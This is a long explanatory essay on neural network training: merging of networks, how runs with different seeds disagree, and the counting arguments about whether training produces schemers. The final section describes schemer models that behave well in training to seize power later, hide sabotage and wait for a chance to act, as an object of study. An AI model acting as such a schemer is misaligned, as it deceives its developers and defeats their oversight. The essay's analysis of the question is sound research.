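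Limited width remains the main obstacle to merging. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, still found large barriers between matched ResNet-20s at the usual width and at twice that width. In networks 16 times as wide, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards a matched partner's raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same step towards an unmatched partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction changed almost nothing. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that a matched partner's weights contain something useful to a network trained separately.

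*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives more reason to doubt the conjecture. It reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, even after reordering their neurons. At large learning rates, SGD seemed to reach a genuinely diverse set of solutions.

### Transformers can also be rotated

Reordering is only one of the changes that preserve a transformer's function. Its layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. We can rotate this list, as we might turn the axes of a graph, and adjust every layer's weights to compensate. The individual numbers change, but the outputs stay the same.

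Theus, Cabodi and colleagues used this freedom to merge independently trained transformers in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). They first estimated the reorderings and the rotation from the weights. Then they repeatedly blended the two networks, with 40 to 60% from each, and adjusted the rotation and reorderings to lower the blend's loss. The table gives the loss barriers for image classifiers and a small version of GPT-2.

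| Model and data | No matching | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 means that the worst blend gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability we would expect from the original models, compared with about 1/77 without matching.

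Although this method trains on the blend's own loss, it mostly relies on a match already present in the weights rather than forcing a fit between unrelated networks. Theus and colleagues found that training left the reorderings of neurons and attention heads essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation.

Later work has not removed the barrier for language models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five collections of text. For models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the barrier on the straight line after matching was between 0.26 and 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced it to about 0.05. A bent path could also join a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer whose weights have a visibly different statistical pattern.

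In very narrow networks, the choice of optimizer can matter more. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem for a network with two hidden neurons in which the perfect solutions suited to AdamW and those suited to Muon lie in separate regions. They proved that every path between these regions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least 1/2. Guess and check does not use an optimizer, so it could not reproduce this difference.

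### What does a successful merge show?

Successful merging is good evidence against the idea that each training run finds an unrelated program. Matching by weights uses neither the data nor the merged network's performance, so it has no opportunity to select a lucky fit between unrelated networks from the 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings per layer.

Some networks can be merged without first matching their neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies designs that make the neurons in a layer unequal from the start, for example by freezing some of their weights at fixed random values. If the differences are large enough, the same neuron tends to learn the same function in separate runs. This doesn't always work, because the neurons may still be interchangeable on real data. If a neuron gets no input from one pixel, for instance, that pixel's value can often be predicted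 from the pixels nearby.

Great width could make merging too easy, though. A very wide layer contains so many neurons that most of them might have a near match in any other network by chance. Entezari and colleagues proved something close to this for untrained networks with one hidden layer. After a suitable reordering, the output of the blend differs from the blend of the two outputs by an amount that shrinks roughly as

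h^(−1/(2d + 4))

where h is the number of hidden neurons and d is the number of inputs. This guarantee is far too weak to explain the experiments. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so halving the guaranteed error would take about 10⁴⁷³ times as many neurons. Chance matches may be much better in practice than the guarantee, but they can't be the whole story, because Ainsworth and colleagues could not merge networks early in training and saw the barrier fall as training went on.

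The evidence also doesn't show that all solutions lie in a single basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly matched networks in pairs, and the ordering that connects network A to B need not be the one that connects A to C. In tests with three networks at once, the barriers decreased as the networks got wider, a first sign that one ordering per network might be enough.

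Two networks can have a barrier of zero between them and still use different mechanisms. In addition modulo 113, for example, one network can look up answers in a table and another can compute them with a rule, while every network on the straight line between them in weight space answers correctly.

A high barrier doesn't show that two networks differ in any interesting way. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that decide whether a point lies in the upper left quarter of a square. One checks the height first, and the other checks the side first. They compute the same function with the same two tests, but none of the four possible orderings of their neurons removes the barrier. Nobody has shown that SGD produces such pairs, and Ainsworth and colleagues take the example as a sign that SGD favours solutions that can be merged.

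Nor does a successful merge guarantee that two networks will treat new data alike, and separate runs do sometimes disagree there. Suppose an agent gives each object in a maze the score

a × (1 if it is red) + b × (1 if it is a door)

and approaches objects that score 1. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, a network with a = 1 and b = 0 behaves perfectly, and so does one with a = 0 and b = 1. Every blend of the two also behaves perfectly, because a and b still add up to 1. There is no barrier in training, but the first network will ignore a blue door and the second will approach it.

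### Separate basins for separate strategies

In practice, barriers sometimes separate networks that generalize differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models (trained already trained models further) on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

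Juneja and colleagues found that the models fine-tuned on each task fell into distinct clusters, with little or no barrier inside a cluster and large barriers between clusters. Researchers had assumed that fine-tuned models would end up in one basin because they usually share a starting point. Tests on specially written examples showed that the clusters corresponded to different strategies. On the first task, models in one cluster behaved on unfamiliar text as if they ignored word order, and so would tend to treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as equivalent. Models in another cluster relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

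Neuron order probably doesn't explain these barriers, because the models inherited their neurons from earlier training. The result also limits what we can infer from the image classifiers that stayed in one basin after sharing 3% of their training. The fine-tuned models had already been trained extensively, yet the random details of fine-tuning could still lead them to different strategies.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) argues that earlier research on connected solutions ignored the mechanisms that networks use. It suggests that similar mechanisms may be one reason the paths between ordinary solutions are so simple. If so, image classifiers may merge easily partly because researchers trained them in similar ways, and networks trained on different data or with different methods may not merge as easily.

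Barriers could still be a useful warning sign. A developer who fine-tunes the same model several times can measure the barriers between the resulting models without knowing which inputs would reveal a difference. A large barrier would be a reason to look for such inputs. Finding no barrier would be much less informative, since two networks can rely on different cues, as the two maze agents do, and still have no barrier between them.

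## How much do runs with different random seeds disagree?

A computer uses a single number, called the random seed, to generate a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Researchers can change the seed and repeat the training to see how much the result depends on these random choices. If the resulting networks behave alike in unfamiliar situations, one run is good evidence of how another would behave. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model once gets only one of several possible models, and may not be able to tell which from its test score.

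### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, the parts of a network that form early vary between runs and last until the end of training. When it is low, runs end up alike whatever they learn first, often because later training replaces the early parts with better ones.

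How to forecast a model's goals depends on how path-dependent training is. Suppose two goals would both produce good behaviour in training. If path dependence is low, a forecaster can compare two finished networks, one with each goal, and ask which the inductive bias favours. If it is high, the forecaster has to work through training stage by stage. The model may learn one goal early and then make so few errors that training never replaces it, even if the other goal would give a simpler finished network. High path dependence also makes tests partway through training more useful, since the traits they detect will probably last. But it means two laboratories with slightly different procedures could end up with quite different models.

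Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on how path-dependent real training is, and commenters on their post expected it to vary between training processes. Comparing seeds is an obvious but imperfect test of this, because results can differ without path dependence. Guess and check follows no path, but if two functions each held half of the posterior, its results would still differ from draw to draw. Comparing seeds can also fail to detect path dependence. If only one run in a million billion ended differently, ordinary reruns would almost certainly not reveal it, but a small deliberate change early in training might still produce that outcome.

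### A hundred models with the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small final layer.

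On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 test items, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect no item that every copy got right.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences where the second doesn't follow from the first, even though all its words appear there. A model that relies on word overlap gets these pairs wrong. In some pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, which keeps the words but changes the meaning. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would score 50%. Across all the pairs where word overlap is misleading, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*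 (2023) reports that the better and worse models lie in the separate basins that Juneja and colleagues found, so the spread isn't just noise around one solution.

All 100 runs made the same error on one kind of passive sentence. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply that the student stopped the doctor, but no run got more than 4% of such sentences right. Evidently a model could do well on the standard test without handling them. Runs can therefore agree even when the training data don't determine the answer, because their shared starting weights or inductive bias determines it.

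### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, where a model must use a misleading cue in the training data to get the best score. In that case, we would expect every run to fail in the same way.

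They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
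|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on standard ones. A model's score on standard photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones.

Runs with similar averages can also disagree on individual images. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 51% of the unfamiliar images in ObjectNet, compared with 25% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this is unsurprising, because models that are wrong three-quarters of the time can give many different wrong answers. Runs of BiT, a larger model trained on more data, disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images and 9% of the standard photographs.

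### Two rules for making a question

Grammar exercises, unlike photographs, can come with a short list of possible rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit every question in training. One moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "does", to the front. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Given "The dog that can't swim can run", the first rule produces "Can't the dog that swim can run?" and the second produces the correct "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

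In each experiment, all 50 networks, each trained with a different random seed, got every ordinary test question right. Their answers on unfamiliar sentences like the one about the dog depended on a second exercise, in which they only had to repeat statements. All 50 failed to learn the correct rule when none of the repeated statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can't swim", but the networks strongly favoured the correct rule when every statement had one. With a mixture, some runs settled at 100% accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences, some settled at 0%, and the rest kept swinging up and down during training.

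These unsettled runs don't fit on a single scale from low to high path dependence. If runs differ because each one keeps its early parts, each run should still be consistent over time. Hebbar and Hubinger had noted that their scale relies on this assumption but left open whether it holds. The unsettled runs differed both from each other and from their own earlier states, so a test halfway through training would have been a poor predictor of the final network.

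Qin and colleagues also varied how many different sentence structures appeared in the repeated statements that had a clause in the middle. With fewer than five, the networks memorized particular structures. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably led to the correct rule. But when 99% of the repeated statements had no clause in the middle, adding variety to the other 1% made the runs settle on the wrong rule.

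### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, so someone who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump in ability when only the odds of success had changed.

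When the grammar exercise was repeated with 80 seeds, networks with three layers clustered around 70% on the unfamiliar sentences. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger network applied a rule more consistently, so the runs differed more from one another.

To test something closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Over 80 repetitions, the models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. When questions made up more than 20% of the text, all 80 models reached about 25%. A version with 1.5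 billion weights reached that level consistently with only 10% questions, but showed the same kind of split when questions were rarer.

Larger models don't always vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on the same language task. Some of the spread in test scores comes from chance in which examples the test set contains. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large.

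Evidence about the leading models of 2025 and 2026 is harder to obtain because training many copies of a large model is prohibitively expensive, according to Zhao and colleagues. Their Qwen experiment reran only the last part of training, on models from 2024. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that their BERT models would have varied more if the pre-training had also differed each time, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the pre-training seed affected results on similar traps. None of these experiments shows how much a frontier model would change if its developer retrained it from scratch.

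### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that agree on every answer may still compute those answers differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The "clock" algorithm adds angles on a circle, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

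An ordinary clock face shows why a midpoint is enough. The sums 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all give 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 3 and 9. A network can therefore read the answer 6 from that line. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. This weakness appears in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c:

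clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is zero for opposite numbers. Using several circles with different step sizes makes up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

The design of the network largely determined which algorithm it learned. Transformers use attention to combine information from different positions in the input. When Zhong and colleagues made attention the same for every input, the networks learned the pizza algorithm, and with ordinary attention they learned the clock algorithm. Between these two settings, the change from one algorithm to the other was fairly sharp. Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles.

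### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. The networks use a looser version, in which the neurons for each circle narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that circle, and several circles combined single out the right one. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in their experiments.

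Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention formed almost the same flat disc, the shape that taking midpoints produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. If they are right, this also casts doubt on the multiplication step in Nanda and colleagues' account. However, the network's design still made a difference, because one that received the two numbers side by side, not added together, formed a doughnut-like surface in four dimensions.

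Whether these networks use one algorithm or several depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm they describe to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The shared description is a real discovery, but it doesn't predict which circles a particular run will use.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality, where similar training always produces the same internal parts, from weak universality, where the parts follow common principles but vary from network to network. In one task, networks had to combine two shuffles of five objects into a single shuffle, with 120 possible answers. The paper found that the networks represent each shuffle by tables of numbers and multiply the tables. The simplest table is a single number, +1 if the shuffle takes an even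 number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the signs of two shuffles gives the sign of the combined one, which rules out half of the answers.

The seed affected which tables a network learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. But according to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and co-authors later found a different algorithm, based on sets of related shuffles, in networks trained under identical conditions. It is hard to be sure that two runs learn the same algorithm while researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks learn.

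### Similar representations, different behaviour

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed in 2024, suggests that this variety should shrink as networks become more capable. The networks' internal representations would converge on a shared model of the world, even if the networks have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The usual evidence is that two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

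Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such comparisons measure the right thing, because networks may learn similar features in different ways. The results also depend on the inputs. In mazes where the doors are the only red things, a network that represents redness would look identical to one that represents doors.

Networks with the same representations can still behave differently. The 100 BERT models started with identical representations of language, but fine-tuning made some rely on word overlap much more than others. A network can represent several cues and use only one of them for its answers, so the hypothesis could be true even if runs continue to disagree about unfamiliar cases.

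### When more data makes runs agree

In these experiments, runs agreed most where the training data determined the answer. They disagreed when several rules fitted the data about equally well and training could reach each about as easily. The second condition matters because more than one rule was also possible for the passive sentences and the simplest grammar data, yet every run made the same mistake.

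More data helps if it includes cases where the rules give different answers. It can also help indirectly, as when the repeated statements made the correct rule easier to learn without including any questions that required it. But a small amount of helpful data can increase disagreement between runs before a larger amount removes it. In the grammar exercise, every run failed without helpful statements, and results varied most when both kinds of statement were present.

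A developer who wants to know whether a model's behaviour depends on the seed therefore needs enough runs, and tests on which the possible rules give different outputs. If one seed in ten leads to a bad rule, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will produce one. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

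## Do counts of possible programs tell us what goals to expect?

Nobody can afford to retrain a leading AI model hundreds of times, so some researchers try to estimate the odds of bad goals in advance. They ask what share of the possible models that would pass training are schemers, meaning models that behave well only to serve some later goal. Almost any goal might give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that behaves well for better reasons seems to need a particular goal.

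### From many goals to a likely schemer

The fullest statement of this counting argument comes from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. He supposes that training has produced a capable model that pursues goals and understands its own training. The training rewards it for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the period over which training rewards results. Four kinds of model would then score well. One wants gold coins in the episode, as its developers intended. Another wants something that nearly always comes with those coins, and another wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible for all time, and it collects coins as a way to gain power later. The argument then has four steps:

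1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals.
3. So more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as power. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) thinks this idea may be too murky to have made any real predictions. Carlsmith has narrower doubts. Training might keep changing a model's goal no matter how well the model behaves, and a good chance to take power might never come. Either would make scheming worthwhile for fewer goals.

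The move from step 3 to step 4 is the main problem. Carlsmith calls the version that makes this move directly the "strict" counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it, because it treats every model that scores well as equally likely. Factories build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. In his toy example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the options, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. But the extra steps only help if something in training favours the non-schemer, since both kinds of model score well.

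Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument somewhat persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so we should take that possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to rule it out. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob likes. The ratio is some evidence about where he ate last night, but it doesn't make the odds ten to one. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he estimated about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it was trained in the usual way, pursued goals, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

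Hubinger's version, in a 2022 talk called *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares models to people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal follows it for what he expects to gain. Hubinger counts only one Jesus, because only one set of values matches God's exactly. He counts several Luthers, who identify the Bible in different ways, and many more Pascals, who can want almost anything. He presents this count as a first pass at measuring simplicity, meaning how many bits it takes to pick out a model of each kind. He gives a separate argument for the case where training is highly path-dependent.

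### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. An overfitting network matches the training data but fails on new data. It can fail in any way, whereas a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalize, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

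Their example is the addition of two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on just 992 of these problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992, and the share of them that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do generalize. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions, but they usually generalize better. SGD finds good solutions even though bad ones exist. Researchers have found "poisoned" networks close to the good ones.

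Belrose and Pope argue that both forms of the counting argument fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Those probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them by the face that lands on top, a die has six equally likely results. If we divide them by orientation in space, the die should often come to rest on a corner. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

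Carlsmith replied in a comment on the essay that a high probability of overfitting would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. We have since learned that SGD doesn't favour overfitting, but this tells us about scheming only if schemers share the property that makes SGD avoid overfitted networks. Similarly, learning that Bob plays golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses doesn't tell us where he eats. A schemer also generalizes in one sense, since it pursues the same goal during and after training. Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would start by giving each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer.

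The parody refutes the strict argument, because it has the same form and a false conclusion. It gives much less support to a figure of 0.1%. Matthew Barnett agreed in another comment on the essay that counting arguments are weak, but he found that figure far too confident. He thought developers might reward deception by mistake, which would make scheming more likely regardless of how many schemers are possible.

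### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger and other defenders replied that we should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. A program that draws a straight line still draws it after someone adds comments or useless instructions, so a count of programs includes the same function many times.

As in the machine with 20 random bits, short programs leave more bits free. Among all strings of N bits, a behaviour whose shortest program has K bits therefore has about

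2^(N − K)

versions. With N at one million, a 1,000-bit rule has 2^999,000 versions and a 500,000-bit table has 2^500,000. The rule outnumbers the table by 2^499,000 to one, and a larger N would leave this ratio unchanged.

The parody fails even though there are many more tables than rules. A program that stores the answers to the 992 addition problems needs about 14,200 bits for them. All the programs that start with this list, whatever they do on other problems, together have only 2^(N − 14,200) versions. If the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, it has over 2^13,000 times as many versions as all of these programs combined. The vast number of functions that overfit makes little difference, because a typical one takes about 179 megabytes to specify.

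The corrected count predicts that networks should generalize. But it favours schemers only if their programs are shorter, so it is now also a claim about simplicity. One defender called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. For example, "The goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and it covers many more goals.

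Comparing a schemer with a helpful model therefore depends on two numbers. Suppose that aiming a model at the intended goal fixes G bits of its program, and that a schemer can have anything in those places. Suppose also that a schemer needs S bits of its own to get from its goal to good behaviour in training, and that the helpful model can leave those bits free. Schemers then outnumber helpful models by

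2^(G − S)

to one. If G is 50 and S is 20, there are about a billion schemers for each helpful model. If S is 60, there are about a thousand helpful models for each schemer. Defenders can argue that S is small, because a powerful AI must be able to plan anyway and a schemer only has to apply that ability to its own training. The large margin between the rule and the table is no help here, because a schemer wouldn't be a table. It might be a short program with an unwanted goal.

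Weight settings are harder to count than strings of bits. Another critic, who had published theorems that count possible goals, agreed that measuring volume in weight space is better than counting functions. But he pointed out that nobody knows how much of that volume schemers fill, and that a failed argument can't always be repaired. He considered results about Solomonoff's prior irrelevant to neural networks. The defenders had not always distinguished weights from functions. When someone asked about this after the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger said that by "model space" he meant either one, and that the two correspond almost one to one. If they did, the padding calculation would fail, because it depends on some functions having vastly more versions than others.

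### How many bits does a goal take?

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a model would save by having a simpler goal. If a language model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to identify what its trainers want in order to provide it. A simpler goal might therefore save only the weights needed to turn that concept into a goal.

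Hubinger sometimes describes this as a "pointer" from the goal to a concept that the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to give each one its own number. If each bit takes one weight, a pointer to the intended goal needs at most about 50 more weights than a pointer to the simplest goal. It might not need any extra weights. The Japanese idea of wabi-sabi, which finds beauty in imperfect and impermanent things, is harder to learn than the idea of pleasure, but someone who understands both can probably pursue either one just as easily.

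Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on how simplicity affects training. Carlsmith mostly considers the possibility that a model can use the weights it saves to earn more reward, and 50 spare weights out of a trillion would add almost none. But in a weighted draw where each extra bit halves the probability, 50 extra bits make a goal about a million billion times less likely. Any extra bits that scheming requires would lower its probability at the same rate. The simplicity bias measured in small networks doesn't settle which account applies, because those experiments compared functions of a few inputs, not goals inside a model that already understands the world.

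The choice of language matters much more here than for tables and rules. Hardly any sensible change of programming language would reverse a difference of 499,000 bits, but a difference of 50 bits could easily disappear if the language had a short word for "what the trainers want". In a trained network, the nearest thing to a language is the set of concepts it has learned, and the task and the reward are probably prominent among them. Carlsmith notes that if prominence in training makes a goal simpler, the intended goal becomes simpler too. If prominence doesn't matter, the argument leads to strange predictions, such as that a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible because hydrogen was the simplest thing to want.

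It's also unclear why a bias towards simple functions should extend to goals. Simple theories tend to predict well because the world has simple patterns, but there is no true goal for a model to discover. Belrose and Pope warn that "simple" may just mean "likely to come out of training", in which case we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to work out what is likely.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitted network could give the same answer every time outside its training data, which is very simple, so a simplicity bias should favour overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the data and then switching to something completely different isn't simple, because the network also has to recognize when to switch. Belrose and Pope make a similar point about schemers, which would have to change their behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that they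 could get away with it. We can therefore describe a schemer by its behaviour, as following a rule with a complicated exception, or by its goal, as always following the simple rule of doing whatever serves that goal.

### Does scheming take too much computation?

A short program can still be slow to run, and a schemer has extra thinking to do. It must work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act, without falling for traps. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a police state where the police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. A schemer that sabotages its developers' work in the meantime also has to hide what it is doing.

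Carlsmith compares this extra thinking with the benefit of a simpler goal. If a network can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the decision uses 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its weights. He concludes that the extra thinking probably matters more, so a comparison of finished models favours non-schemers.

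Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and it compares percentages of two different resources. The network might also do the extra thinking in parallel with useful work. A model with a memory could reach its conclusion once and store it, using extra bits instead of extra time. In a model that thinks for a million steps, ten extra steps are only 0.001% of the total, although checking for traps would add more. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed in larger models, because they have more computation to spare. Carlsmith suspects that both effects could be too small to notice next to ordinary choices, such as when to stop training.

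### Is there a slot for the goal?

These comparisons mostly assume that the candidates have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. This amounts to assuming that the model has a "goal slot" whose contents we could change without affecting anything else.

Belrose and Pope think that many people who worry about scheming rely on this picture to justify counting goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that the principle of indifference applies only to things that explain other things. If goals explain behaviour, we could treat all goals, but not all behaviours, as equally likely, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's proposal and the picture. In their view, goal reductionism, a network learns many rules of thumb for particular situations, and a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

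One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot is inefficient, because the model would have to keep knowledge and skills that its present goal never uses in case another goal needed them. They also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine hospital software in which a language model suggests many surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software would pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. Such a plan might have the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

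Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the dots around it are flies, natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise aim to discover, and that it eats either way.

David Mathers objected, in a comment on their essay, that this treats two questions as one. A pattern of firing neurons in the frog's brain can really represent something, even if no fact determines whether it represents flies or dots. Carlsmith replied that goals often do explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out how to get there. If AI agents plan this way, their goals are more than a summary of what they do. He agreed that scheming would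 be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in the loose sense.

Reductionism also does not solve the original problem. The agent trained in mazes where every door is red will still do one thing or the other when it meets a blue door, whether we call the difference a goal or a habit. Belrose and Pope say that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One reader objected that South Korea's fertility rate is 0.78 children per woman, which is far from what natural selection favours.

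The objection to goal slots still weakens the count, because if a model's motives are tangled up with its skills, we can't swap in one goal after another and count the results. Tangled motives might even be a reason to expect fewer schemers. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get money to make paperclips. The one who loves it would probably develop better habits and a better eye for bricks. Carlsmith finds this argument interesting but speculative, and gives it little weight.

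### Which measure should we use?

An online discussion in 2026 returned to the principle of indifference through Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If we draw a random straight line from edge to edge of the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The writer who started the discussion argued that a "random goal" is just as undefined until someone describes the process that produces it.

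A defender of counting replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure that doesn't have friendliness written into it. The defender called this a counting argument about counting arguments. People can also use such claims to argue for safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) includes a component on the "exponential sparsity of deceptive predictors" in its case for safety.

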